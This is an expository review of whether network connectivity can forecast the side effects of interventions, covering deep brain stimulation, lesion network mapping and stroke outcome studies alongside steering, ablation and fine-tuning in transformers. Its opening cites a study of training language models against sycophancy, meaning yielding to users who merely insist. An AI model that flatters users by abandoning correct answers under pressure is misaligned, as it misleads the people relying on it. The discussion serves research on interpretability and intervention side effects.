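# Forecasting the side effects of interventions from network connectivity, in brains and in transformers

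## What is a collateral effect, and what would it take to forecast one?

A collateral effect, or side effect, is an unintended change in behaviour or internal activity caused by an intervention. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) eases the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through an implanted electrode to a small region deep in the brain. In some patients, it also impairs memory and thinking. In *A brain network for deep brain stimulation induced cognitive decline*, Reich, Hsu and colleagues (2022) studied ten people in whom new stimulation settings relieved these cognitive problems without loss of the motor benefit.

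Interventions can have similar side effects in language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a correct answer when a user merely insists it is wrong. This often made the models less likely to correct a wrong answer when a user gave real evidence.

In both cases someone modified part of a large network to change one behaviour, and another behaviour changed too. The question is whether a map of the network's connections could have shown beforehand which other behaviours would change. A good enough forecast would let a surgeon choose a different electrode contact, or a developer a different edit, before any harm occurs. Neurologists have been trying to make such forecasts for longer, but language model researchers have better access to their networks, since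 they can inspect every connection and repeat an intervention as often as they like.

### Interventions in brains

A lesion is an area of tissue damaged by, for example, a stroke, tumour or injury. A stroke has no intended effect, so its effects can't be called collateral, but lesions are relevant here because neurologists now use maps built from them to anticipate the effects of electrodes. Lesions, unlike scans of ordinary brain activity, also support the causal inference that damage to structure X is enough to impair process Y. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cautions that damage elsewhere may impair Y as well.

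In a resection, a surgeon deliberately creates a lesion by cutting out tissue, such as a tumour or the patch where a patient's seizures begin. The effects of a lesion, whether deliberate or not, rarely stay at the site. Regions that have lost their input from the damaged one can become underactive or overactive while looking intact on a scan, which neurologists call diaschisis. Locating the damage therefore does not necessarily identify the region responsible for the lost function, a point that *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* makes about the lesion method as a whole.

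Electrical stimulation leaves the tissue in place, and a clinician can switch it off. Its effect depends on the settings. Reich and colleagues regard high-frequency DBS (40 to 180 pulses a second) as similar in effect to a lesion, possibly because the pulses overload the circuit's normal signals, while slower pulses may activate the same circuit and have the opposite effect. Surgeons also stimulate the brain for a few seconds at a time during tumour operations to find out which tissue to spare. *Integrating direct electrical brain stimulation with the human connectome* pooled 2,906 stimulation points on the cortex from patients with brain tumours and treated each one as a transient lesion.

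### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries.

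The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues (2021), in the Transformer Circuits Thread, described it as a channel that all the components share. A component "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writes" by adding its result back. Apart from some rescaling along the way, the stream after n layers is a plain sum:

h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

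Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, and a and m are the outputs of the two parts of each layer, attention and the MLP.

Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every possible next token.

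Each transformer component adds its output to a shared sum, from which every later component takes its input. That output stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it. A change to an early layer can therefore have side effects in any later layer, whereas a brain region sends fibres only to some other regions. How strongly a later component responds depends on how sensitive its weights are to the direction of the change.

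Those directions also overlap. A feature, in this field, is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A model with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 features at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and showed that they can represent more features than they have dimensions, provided that only a few features are active at a time. This is called superposition, and it causes features to interfere with one another.

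The interference is easy to calculate for five features in two dimensions. If the five arrows are spread evenly round a circle, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. Pushing the state one unit along one arrow also moves it 0.31 units along each of the two neighbouring arrows and 0.81 units backwards along each of the other two. A real model can keep most overlaps far smaller than this, but with more features than dimensions it cannot make them all zero. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) therefore starts from the premise that "steering is never perfectly targeted".

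Superposition also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 entries, or 128,000 in a wider version. Many of these entries, called features, match a concept a person can name, but the name is a hypothesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts a feature as scientifically useful only once an intervention has confirmed its causal role.

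### Interventions in transformers

Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion. The researcher sets the output of a head, a neuron or a feature to zero, or to its average value, and observes what the model can no longer do.

Steering is the nearest counterpart of stimulation. The researcher adds a chosen vector d to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push. In Duan's experiments, d is the direction of a single SAE feature and α is 1. Duan studies how consistently the push changes the logits across texts and how many other features it disturbs downstream.

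Ablation and steering last only as long as the researcher applies them, whereas weight editing and fine-tuning change the model's stored weights. In weight editing, the researcher computes a change to a chosen set of weights, typically to replace one fact with another. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. The training procedure usually determines which weights change and by how much, so the researcher may not know where in the network the changes happened. The anti-flattery training described at the start of this section was fine-tuning, although Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off when they steered the models instead.

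### Three senses of "connectivity"

Neuroscientists use the word "connectivity" for three different things, and the same distinctions apply to transformers.

Structural connectivity is the physical wiring of a network, such as the cables in a house, the nerve fibres in a brain or the weights in a transformer. Functional connectivity is statistical correlation between the activity of two parts. The kitchen light and the hall light tend to be on at the same hours because the family is at home then, though neither light controls the other. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one part on another, which someone could test in the house by switching off a breaker and checking which lights go out.

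*Brain connectivity* (Sporns, 2007) describes how structural, functional and effective connectivity differ when each is written as a matrix with a row and a column for every region. A structural matrix is mostly empty, since most pairs of regions have no direct link. A functional matrix is full and symmetric, because the correlation of A with B equals the correlation of B with A, so it contains no information about direction. An effective matrix is full and asymmetric, because A may drive B strongly while B hardly affects A. A forecast of side effects needs something like the effective matrix, but most of the brain maps in clinical use come from functional data.

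The substitution is risky because the correlation between two regions may come only from a third, unobserved region that drives them both (Novitskaya, Dümpelmann and Schulze-Bonhage, 2023, *Physiological and pathological neuronal connectivity in the living human brain*). The review *Mapping the Epileptogenic Brain Using Low-Frequency Stimulation* reports that the brain's responses to small electrical pulses overlap extensively with its fibre wiring but correlate only modestly with functional connectivity at rest. In the most thorough comparison it cites, responses within 30 millimetres of the stimulated site matched functional connectivity best, while responses farther away matched the wiring better.

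The three also differ in what an investigator can know before intervening. An investigator can read a transformer's weights exactly. In a living brain, MRI can estimate the course of the large fibre bundles but not the direction in which they carry signals, and only invasive tracing establishes that one region connects directly to another. Functional connectivity is available in advance in both systems, since it requires only observing the network's activity.

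Effective connectivity is awkward to use in a forecast because the direct way to measure it is to intervene. In people this happens mainly in epilepsy clinics, where doctors who have already implanted electrodes to locate a patient's seizures send single pulses through one contact and record the responses at the others. One project pooled 774,445 such responses from 780 patients. But as Novitskaya and colleagues point out, clinicians place the electrodes where they suspect seizures, so any one patient's map covers only a few areas. In a transformer, a researcher can run as many trial interventions as the computing budget allows. But if the researcher tests the same intervention on the same inputs the forecast is meant to cover, the side effects have already been observed and there is nothing left to forecast. Effective connectivity can therefore support a forecast only if it was measured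 under other conditions, such as with a weaker intervention, in an earlier experiment or in other patients.

The influence of one part of a network on another also changes with circumstances. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, in Serious Science's *Dynamic Causal Modelling*, stresses that the coupling between brain regions changes with what a person is doing and attending to. A transformer's parameters stay fixed while it runs, but how much its attention heads attend to each earlier token depends on the text, so a connection that matters for one prompt may have little or no effect for the next.

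### What separates a forecast from an explanation

After a side effect has appeared, researchers can nearly always find some connection that accounts for it. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argued that researchers in many fields wrongly assume that a statistical model that explains well will also predict well. Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2025), in *The challenge of long-term stroke outcome prediction*, complain that stroke researchers often write "prediction" when they have only found a correlation within one sample of patients, and a sufficiently complex model can fit any set of data points.

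A forecast, then, has to be complete before the outcome can influence it. Duan meets this condition strictly, computing every predictor before steering anything. Most clinical studies meet it in a weaker sense. The patients' outcomes are already on file, but the investigators use only information that a doctor would have had at the time.

A forecast must also be tested on new cases, usually by cross-validation. Investigators divide their patients into, say, five groups, fit the model on four, test it on the fifth, and rotate until every patient has served as a test case. When Sperber and colleagues used cross-validation with 685 stroke patients, lesion maps forecast stroke severity at 24 hours reasonably well. Forecasts of the patients' condition three months later were close to chance, even though the same data contained statistically significant associations between lesion site and three-month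 outcome. Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux (2020), in *Establishment of Best Practices for Evidence for Prediction*, advise against attempting prediction with fewer than several hundred observations, and many stimulation studies have far fewer.

Finally, a forecast from connectivity has to be more accurate than simpler forecasts. The simplest predicts the average outcome for every patient. For lesions, a forecast based on size is harder to beat. Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2023), in *Stroke lesion size*, compared predictions from a 98,301-point map of each lesion with predictions from its volume alone. On held-out patients, the map accounted for 36% of the variation in stroke severity and volume accounted for 32%. For disability at three months, both were correct about 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common outcome.

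Lesion location is an even harder baseline to beat, because any estimate of which connections a lesion has cut starts from where the lesion is. In the 2025 study, location alone accounted for 41% of the variation in early severity, while estimated disconnection accounted for 29%. This is a reason for caution about forecasting from connectivity, but a limited one, because the severity score combines many deficits and the team inferred the cut fibres from an atlas of healthy brains.

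In a transformer, the corresponding baselines are how often a feature is active, how strongly it activates, and how strong the intervention is. A stronger intervention causes more disturbance regardless of how the network is connected, so a predictor that only tracks intervention strength contains no information about connectivity.

### Measures of accuracy

Three measures of accuracy recur in this literature. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and outcomes follow a straight line. Rank correlation, or Spearman's ρ, is the same calculation applied to the order of the cases, so it rewards a forecast that puts them in the right sequence even if the sizes are wrong. That is sufficient for someone who only wants to pick the safest of several features to steer. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecast accounts for:

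R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is an outcome, ŷ is its forecast and ȳ is the average outcome. A score of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always forecasting the average. The score can fall below 0 on new cases.

Squaring r does not in general give R². A forecast that is always twice the true value still has an r of 1, but its R² is lower, which is why Poldrack and colleagues recommend computing R² from the sums of squares above rather than from the correlation. In the 2025 stroke study, the two were close, with an r of 0.67, which squares to 0.45, and an R² of 0.41. When a paper reports only r, its square is still useful as an upper limit on R². A forecast with an r of 0.4 accounts for at most 16% of the variation.

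## How do neurologists predict symptoms from the site of a lesion?

The older way to find the brain region responsible for a symptom is to collect patients who have it, draw their lesions on one template brain and look for where the drawings overlap. This works well for some symptoms, such as weakness on one side of the body, which often follows damage to the corticospinal tract, the fibre bundle that carries movement commands from the cortex to the spinal cord. For other symptoms, the lesions have no common location. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* gives the example of amnesia after lesions that spare the hippocampus, the structure most closely tied to memory. Hemichorea, an involuntary jerking of one side of the body, also occurs after lesions outside the subthalamic nucleus, its classic site.

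*Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders* points out that damage to a single region can produce quite different symptoms in different people, or several at once in the same person. This is more common than the reverse. Anyone who wants to forecast side effects faces this problem, because they start from one site and need to predict all the consequences.

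A lesion can disturb intact regions that have lost their input from the damaged one. Constantin von Monakow, a neurologist in Zurich, introduced the term "diaschisis" for this effect in 1914. If a symptom arises in region X, then a lesion in any of several places that send input to X might cause it, and a lesion in a place that sends input to many regions might cause many symptoms.

Scans of stroke patients show disturbances of this kind. *A novel stroke lesion network mapping approach* (Pini, Salvalaggio and colleagues, 2021) summarises them: activity in the two hemispheres becomes less correlated, while networks within a hemisphere whose activity is normally separate become more correlated. The size of these changes correlates with both the patient's early deficits and the later recovery. Griffis, Metcalf and colleagues (2020), in *Damage to the shortest structural paths between brain regions*,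 linked the disturbances to damaged wiring. They looked at both direct disconnections, where the lesion cuts the fibres between two regions, and indirect ones, where it breaks the shortest route between two regions that are connected through others.

Some distant effects, however, come from reduced blood flow rather than lost connections. A stroke deep in the brain can leave parts of the cortex with enough blood to survive but too little to function. Sperber, Rosenzopf and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection*, note that this shortage can explain why some patients with deep strokes fail to notice things on their left. If the affected cortex also happened to be connected to the lesion, a network map would appear to predict the symptom even though low blood flow caused it.

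### Lesion network mapping, step by step

Aaron Boes and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping (LNM) in 2015, in *Network localization of neurological symptoms from focal brain lesions*. They first applied it to peduncular hallucinosis, a rare syndrome in which people see vivid figures or scenes after damage far from the visual cortex. The 23 patients' lesions hardly overlapped, but in healthy people, activity at 22 of the 23 lesion sites is negatively correlated with activity in the same part of the visual cortex. The method needs only an ordinary clinical scan of each patient, which helps explain why it spread. The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* counted more than 200 papers and at least seven ongoing clinical trials by April 2026.

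First, a person outlines the lesion on the patient's scan, slice by slice. Software then warps the scan to fit a standard brain, so that a given coordinate refers to the same place in every patient. The lesion interferes with this step because it has no counterpart in the healthy standard brain. To handle this, Pini and colleagues filled the lesion with a mirror image of the tissue on the opposite side of the brain before warping.

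From this point on the patient's own brain plays no part. The investigators turn to functional MRI scans of healthy people lying at rest. Functional MRI follows changes in blood oxygen, a rough index of neural activity, in many thousands of small cubes called voxels. For each healthy person, the program averages the signal over all the voxels that fall inside the patient's lesion outline. It then computes the correlation r between that average and the signal in every other voxel of the brain. Correlations do not average well as they stand, so the program converts each one with Fisher's transformation,

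z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

and takes the mean of z over all the healthy people. Akdeniz, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion Network Mapping of Acute Neurological Deficits and Its Prognostic Value*, used a normative connectome built from 1,000 people; Pini and colleagues used 173, scanned in a stronger magnet, and Sperber and Rosenzopf's team 100.

The result is one whole-brain map per patient, with positive values where activity in healthy brains rises and falls with activity at the lesion site and negative values where it moves in the opposite direction. To find a network common to a symptom, investigators usually apply a threshold to each map to classify each voxel as connected to the lesion or not, then overlay the maps. They might keep the voxels connected to at least 75% of the lesions.

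Overlap alone is weak evidence, because some regions correlate with so much of the brain that almost any collection of lesions would be connected to them. The last step is therefore to compare the lesions with others that caused different symptoms, and to keep a voxel only if connection to it is more common among the lesions that caused the symptom in question. A critique published in 2026 focuses on how well this comparison protects against false results.

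A variant of the method replaces the yes-or-no question with symptom scores. Suppose patient i has a score yᵢ, and the map for that patient's lesion has the value zᵢᵥ at voxel v. The investigators compute, at each voxel, the correlation across patients

wᵥ = corr(zᵢᵥ, yᵢ)

The map of w is then positive wherever stronger connection to the lesion goes with worse symptoms. To forecast a new patient's symptom, one compares the lesion's connectivity map with the map of w, voxel by voxel. The closer the match, the worse the expected symptom.

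Akdeniz and colleagues scored patients against a symptom network in two ways. Their main score added up the network's values at the voxels the lesion had destroyed. The alternative was the map-to-map match just described. The two can give different results because the first depends on whether the lesion lies inside the network and the second on whether it is connected to the network.

### Estimating which fibres a lesion cuts

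A competing method uses structural connectivity. Investigators use diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, to reconstruct the fibre bundles of healthy people as many thousands of computed lines called streamlines. They then map the patient's lesion onto these streamlines and delete every one that enters it.

Khalilian, Godefroy and colleagues (2025), in *Post-stroke outcome prediction based on lesion-derived features*, estimated which fibres the lesions of 340 stroke patients would have cut in each of 403 healthy people. Each voxel in a patient's map holds the proportion of healthy people in whom the lesion would have cut a fibre passing through that voxel. Predictions improved when the researchers discarded disconnections that appeared in only a few of the healthy brains.

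The two methods differ in how they handle damage to white matter, the tissue made up of the fibres themselves. Streamlines that pass through a lesion on their way between two healthy regions are correctly counted as cut. LNM has to use the functional MRI signal at the lesion site, which is weak in white matter. Its amplitude is a quarter to a half lower than in grey matter, by the figures Pini and colleagues cite, and heartbeat and breathing easily obscure it. This seriously limits LNM in stroke, the disease that supplies most of the patients, because most strokes are in or near the white matter deep in the brain.

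### The test on stroke patients

Neurologists can explain a symptom by finding a network that patients share. In 2020, Alessandro Salvalaggio and colleagues tested whether such maps could also predict symptoms. They studied 132 people about two weeks after a first stroke and tried to predict how badly each was impaired in vision, movement, language, spatial attention, spatial memory and verbal memory. They made separate predictions from the outline of the lesion, the estimated fibre disconnection and an LNM-style map of functional disconnection.

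A brain map contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and with 132 patients an ordinary regression could fit any set of scores perfectly. The group therefore boiled each type of map down to a modest number of components and used ridge regression, which chooses weights w that minimise

Σ(y − Xw)² + λΣw²

where X holds the components. The second term penalises large weights, so the model leans on a component only if it helps a good deal. To test the forecasts, they used leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the test group is a single patient each time.

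The lesion outlines and the fibre estimates predicted symptoms about equally well, with R² between 0.16 and 0.58 in every domain except verbal memory, where both were near 0.05. The functional maps did poorly, with R² between 0.01 and 0.18 in every domain except loss of the right visual field, where it reached 0.38. Yet the regions weighted in the functional models were anatomically plausible in every domain, so a reader could not have told from the maps alone how weak the predictions were.

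Mean R² across the domains was 0.32 for lesion location, 0.27 for structural disconnection and 0.12 for functional disconnection. In the exchange of letters that followed, Boes and, separately, Alexander Cohen and colleagues defended lesion network mapping (LNM). When LNM's developers redid the functional analysis with their own procedure, they got a mean R² of 0.27. If that result is right, the original analysis captured less than half of the variance that LNM can explain.

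The redone figure deserves less weight than the other three, though. Salvalaggio's figures came from leave-one-out predictions that used the same procedure for each kind of map. The developers chose their procedure knowing how the first attempt had turned out, which makes it a weaker test of forecasting even when each patient's score is left out of the fit. Even at face value, the redone figure only brings LNM level with the fibre estimate, slightly below a plain map of the damage.

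The defenders' objection that LNM is poorly suited to large strokes has some merit. LNM averages the signal over the whole lesion. If a lesion covers equal parts of k networks whose signals are unrelated, the average correlates with each of them at only 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two networks and 0.5 for four. If the signals of two networks tend to move in opposite directions, they partly cancel. A small lesion in one nucleus, like those in Boes's hallucination patients, avoids both problems. A stroke that destroys a large part of one hemisphere produces an average that doesn't closely resemble any single network.

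Pini and colleagues, from the same group as Salvalaggio, tried to fix this. In 123 patients from the same American stroke project, they identified the voxels inside each lesion whose signals rise and fall together in healthy people, and used only those as the starting point for their maps. Most of these voxels lay in grey matter, where the signal is good. The new maps matched known brain networks better and correlated more strongly with the patients' deficits, but they did no better than the old ones in leave-one-out prediction.

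Neither sharper anatomy nor stronger correlations improved the forecast for individual new patients, which clearly illustrates the gap between explaining and predicting. This result also weakens the objection about large strokes, because a cleaner signal should have helped if blurring had been the main problem. Pini and colleagues suspect instead that a stroke changes how distant regions interact, even when neither region has a direct link to the lesion, and that a map of healthy brains doesn't show those changes.

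In a subgroup of Salvalaggio's patients, functional connectivity measured in the patients themselves after the stroke predicted deficits clearly better than the estimate from healthy brains, especially in cognition. However, *Using in vivo functional and structural connectivity to predict chronic stroke aphasia deficits* found that patients' own structural and functional connectivity predicted language and cognitive scores long after a stroke no better than the lesion did, and explained nothing the lesion had left unexplained. A more basic problem for forecasting side effects is that a scan made after the damage already contains part of the outcome. A surgeon who is still deciding where to cut can use only a scan of the intact brain or a map of other people's brains.

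### What the newer studies compare it with

Whether connectivity seems to help depends a good deal on the model it is compared with. The most striking gain comes from a conference abstract, *Prediction of Post-stroke Motor Recovery Benefits from Measures of Sub-acute Widespread Network Damages*, which reports predictions of arm recovery three months after a stroke in 37 patients. Adding measures of damage to the whole fibre network raised R² from 0.38 to 0.68. As Khalilian and colleagues describe it, the comparison model included age, initial impairment, lesion size and a measure of the corticospinal tract, but no map of the lesion. The study also used 18 network measures for 37 patients, far fewer than the several hundred observations that Poldrack and colleagues recommend. Khalilian and colleagues cite a similar result, in which a model of structural disruption predicted cognitive scores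 with an R² of 0.56, against 0.37 for lesion volume alone.

Connectivity measures tend to lose their advantage when they are compared with a full map of the lesion. Khalilian and colleagues tested their 340 patients six months after the stroke on movement, mental speed and executive function, which covers planning and switching between tasks. Structural connectivity predicted the scores about as well as the lesion outlines did, and functional connectivity did worse. (They measured functional connectivity by taking the correlation matrix of healthy people and setting to zero every connection of a region that the lesion had disconnected, which differs from standard LNM.) Connectivity also had no advantage in the study of 685 stroke patients described earlier, where lesion location was a better predictor than estimated disconnection.

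Studies of aphasia, the loss of language, disagree about whether disconnection helps predict symptoms once lesion location is known. *Mapping lesion, structural disconnection, and functional disconnection to symptoms in semantic aphasia* lists several studies in which it did and several in which it added little or nothing. One explanation the paper reports is that a lesion mostly cuts the fibres next to it, so the lesion map and the disconnection map carry nearly the same information. The paper also suggests that the choice of patients may matter. If investigators recruit people because they have a deficit tied to a known patch of cortex, damage to that patch will account for most of the predictive power.

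Other evidence, some of it from larger samples, suggests that connectivity can add to what lesion location predicts. *Prediction of stroke severity* (Bonkhoff, 2024) compared lesion volume, lesion location and both kinds of disconnection across three independent datasets of 109, 638 and 794 patients, a more demanding design than leaving out one patient at a time from a single hospital's records. Estimates of disconnection appear to improve forecasts of severity in the first days after a stroke. Network maps have also accounted for variation in one-year outcomes that lesion location missed, with functional maps doing best for language and structural maps for movement. The gain is inconsistent, however, and seems to depend on the symptom.

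The results directly conflict on the question patients ask most, which is how well they will be living in a few months. Akdeniz and colleagues pooled 565 people from two Berlin studies and derived a network for each of seven deficits that doctors score on admission, such as weakness or loss of language. They then replaced the doctors' scores with the extent of damage to each network and modelled the patients' disability at three months or a year. The network scores did not predict disability better than the doctors' scores. Age and overall severity on admission, which can be assessed without a connectome, remained the best predictors.

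Akdeniz and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,500 patients in which similar network scores did improve forecasts of recovery at three months beyond clinical information. One possible reason for the difference is that the strokes in Berlin were mostly mild. Half the patients scored 3 or less on a severity scale that runs to 42, and the typical outcome was so good that it left little variation to predict. Another possible reason is that a sample thirteen times as large can detect an improvement too small to matter in patient care.

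A different use of network maps did better in a small study. In *Large-scale network topography of stroke predicts functional outcome after mechanical thrombectomy*, Bisogno, Pini and colleagues (2025) studied 70 people who had had a clot removed from the brain. They described each lesion by its distribution over the regions of an atlas, and compared several atlases. Descriptions based on functional networks accounted for 38% of the variation in disability at three months, compared with 34% for white matter bundles and 15% for arterial territories, although with 70 patients the difference between 38% and 34% is not meaningful. The team also estimated each patient's structural and functional disconnection, and both were associated with disability. However, these forecasts used the lesion's location instead, and connectivity served to define the regions in which it was described. This may be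 a more realistic way to use connectivity.

The deep strokes that Sperber and Rosenzopf's team examined should have been a good case for lesion network mapping (LNM), since the damage was small, the cortex was intact and the symptom, spatial neglect, normally follows cortical damage. In 43 patients, LNM found no cortical region whose connection to the lesion was associated with neglect after correction for the number of places tested. A Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish evidence for no association from insufficient evidence, indicated that the sample was too small to settle the matter. The fibre analysis found a few streamlines associated with neglect, 12 out of some 88,000 tested for strokes in the basal ganglia, a group of deep nuclei. Damage to the long fibre bundles that connect parts of the cortex correlated weakly with neglect, but none of those correlations remained significant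 after correction.

### Does damage to hubs cause broader deficits?

The forecasts so far each concern a single symptom. A simpler forecast would cover only how widespread the consequences will be. The natural predictor is whether the lesion strikes a hub, but there are several ways to define a hub.

The plainest is degree, the sum of a region's connections. By this measure much of the default mode network scores highly, a set of regions that are most active when a person is not engaged in any task. But a region can have a high degree simply because it belongs to a large network whose members all correlate with each other. The participation coefficient measures something else, namely how evenly a region's connections spread over different networks:

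P = 1 − Σ(kₛ / k)²

Here k is the region's degree and kₛ is the part of that degree that goes to network s. A region with all its connections in one network has P = 0, however many connections it has. A region whose connections divide equally among four networks has P = 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75. Neuroscientists call a region with a high P a connector.

In *Focal brain lesions to critical locations cause widespread disruption of the modular organization of the brain* (2012), Caterina Gratton and colleagues scanned resting patients with focal lesions and measured how distinctly each brain still divided into separate networks. Damage to connectors, the regions that link different networks, made the division less distinct even in the undamaged hemisphere, while damage to regions that were well connected only within their own network did not.

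In *Network measures predict neuropsychological outcome after brain injury* (2014), David Warren and colleagues compared cognitive problems in two groups of patients with brain lesions. Nineteen had lesions at one of six sites where several networks meet, and eleven had lesions at one of two sites with a high degree (many connections). The first group had severe problems across many areas of cognition, while the second group's problems were narrower. These results complicate the common summary of the field, given in *Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders*, that lesions of cortical hubs cause widespread deficits and lesions of specialised networks cause narrow ones. That paper uses the default mode network as its example of a hub, but Warren's group had argued that prominent parts of the network look like hubs only because of how people count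 connections.

That finding came from only thirty patients, and a much larger study gave it weaker support. *Cognitive impairment after focal brain lesions is better predicted by damage to structural than functional network hubs* (Justin Reber and colleagues, 2021) examined general cognitive impairment in two groups of 402 and 102 patients with focal lesions. Damage to grey matter with a high participation coefficient had only a weak and inconsistent association with impairment, and six other measures of grey matter hubs were no better at predicting it. Impairment was more strongly associated with damage to white matter through which many connections pass.

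Khalilian and colleagues' results loosely fit this picture. Their forecasts were worse when they reduced each patient's damaged network to one number per region, such as the loss in its total connections, than when they used the lesion outline or the fibre map. They were predicting specific deficits, so we can't infer much about breadth, but the results suggest that a region's total is a poor substitute for knowing which connections it has lost.

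### What connectivity can add to location and size

Both LNM and the fibre method combine the lesion outline, which already gives the lesion's location and size, with a fixed set of scans from healthy people. Two patients with identical outlines therefore get identical maps, whatever their age or the state of the rest of their brain.

The connectome shows which separate places in brains generally belong to the same circuit. A model that predicts symptoms from lesion location alone has to learn this from examples. Given several hundred strokes and a common symptom, it can learn much of this, so the connectome adds little, which is roughly what the head-to-head comparisons found. But it can learn almost nothing from 23 patients whose lesions scarcely overlap, and knowing that the lesion sites share a connection may then be the only way to predict anything about the next case.

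By this reasoning, connectivity should be most useful where nobody has yet observed the effects of damage, as is usually the case when someone plans a new intervention. Few of the stroke studies test predictions for such places. Cross-validation holds back patients at random, and since strokes follow the arteries, a held-back patient's lesion is nearly always close to those of other patients in the training data. A sharper test would hold back every patient with damage in one part of the brain and use each method to forecast their symptoms from data on patients with lesions elsewhere.

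## Can connectivity predict the side effects of brain stimulation and surgery?

Stimulation and surgery are the closest clinical parallels to a planned intervention on a transformer because clinicians choose the site, which they can't do with a stroke. A surgeon chooses where to put an electrode, and a neurologist can later change which of its contacts deliver current. Investigators can also compare two stimulation settings in the same person, whereas a stroke allows no such comparison.

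Clinicians already forecast some side effects from the electrode's position alone. *Opportunities of connectomic neuromodulation* lists their rules of thumb for the subthalamic nucleus, a common DBS target in Parkinson's disease. An electrode too far to the side can cause muscle contractions and slurred speech, while one too near the midline can cause tingling, unsteadiness and sweating. An electrode that is too high can cause freezing, and one that is too low can cause impulsivity and mania. A connectivity forecast is useful only if it predicts side effects better than rules like these.

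### From an electrode setting to a score

A typical DBS electrode has four contacts. A setting specifies which contacts are active, the strength of the current, the length of each pulse and the number of pulses per second. In the larger of Reich and colleagues' two patient groups, typical values were 3.2 milliamps, 60 microseconds and just under 150 pulses per second.

To estimate which tissue a setting excites, software locates the electrode on a scan taken after surgery. It divides the surroundings into small tetrahedra, gives each one a conductivity σ according to whether it contains grey matter, white matter, metal or insulation, and solves

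∇·(σ∇φ) = 0

for the voltage φ. The equation expresses the fact that current does not pile up anywhere in the tissue. The steepness of the voltage, |∇φ|, is the strength of the electric field. The volume of tissue activated (VTA) is the region where the field exceeds a threshold, usually 0.2 volts per millimetre. In the 33 patients whom Wang, Akram and colleagues (2021) studied in *Normative vs. patient-specific brain connectivity in deep brain stimulation*, VTAs averaged 149 cubic millimetres on the left and 175 on the right, about the volume of a ball just under 7 millimetres across.

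The threshold is crude because it assumes nerve fibres of one particular thickness and direction, as Irmen, Horn and colleagues (2020) point out in *Left Prefrontal Connectivity Links Subthalamic Stimulation with Depressive Symptoms*. Some teams therefore weight the tissue by field strength instead, though when Irmen's team tried both methods, the forecasts were about equally accurate.

The next step is to compute a connectivity profile from the VTA. For functional connectivity, the VTA takes the place of the lesion outline in lesion network mapping. For structural connectivity, the program selects every streamline in a normative connectome that passes through the VTA and counts how many of them cross each voxel elsewhere in the brain.

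Investigators turn a profile into a score using the symptom-score variant of lesion network mapping, with the outcomes of earlier DBS patients in place of symptom scores. A new patient's score is how closely their profile matches the resulting map. Andreas Horn and colleagues established the approach in 2017 for the benefit of stimulation in Parkinson's disease, training a map on 51 patients at one centre and testing it on 44 at another. When Wang and colleagues applied Horn's map to their own 33 patients, its scores correlated with motor improvement at about 0.3.

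### A risk map for cognitive decline

Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus reduces the motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease by 40 to 60%, according to Reich and colleagues, but up to 15 to 20% of patients decline cognitively. The decline can develop slowly under settings that work well for movement. A neurologist adjusting the device can see tremor change during the visit but can't see the effect on memory, so a forecast of cognitive decline would be especially useful.

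The ten patients whose data produced the map had each used two stimulation settings, one that impaired their working memory and one that did not. They were tested on the n-back task, in which a person hears a list and repeats the item from n places earlier. Motor scores under the two settings were almost identical, at 30.0 and 30.5 points. Because each patient was compared with themselves, differences between patients in age, disease stage or the electrode's path through the brain could not explain the results.

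Reich's team first tested whether harmful VTAs covered any voxel more often than harmless ones did. They found no significant difference at any voxel, even without correcting for the number of tests. They then measured how strongly each VTA was connected, in 1,000 healthy brains, to the subiculum, a region next to the hippocampus. They had chosen this region beforehand, and an earlier study had linked it to lesions that cause amnesia. Harmful VTAs were more strongly connected to it than harmless ones (P = 0.015).

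As with lesions, the team computed each connectivity profile from the location, so the connectivity analysis contained no extra information about the patients and doesn't show that location is unimportant. In both cases, the connectome helps by making different locations comparable. A comparison of locations alone finds something only if reprogramming moved the current out of the same voxels in several people. If one patient's VTA moved up and another's moved back, no voxel stands out, even though both moves may have weakened the connection to the subiculum.

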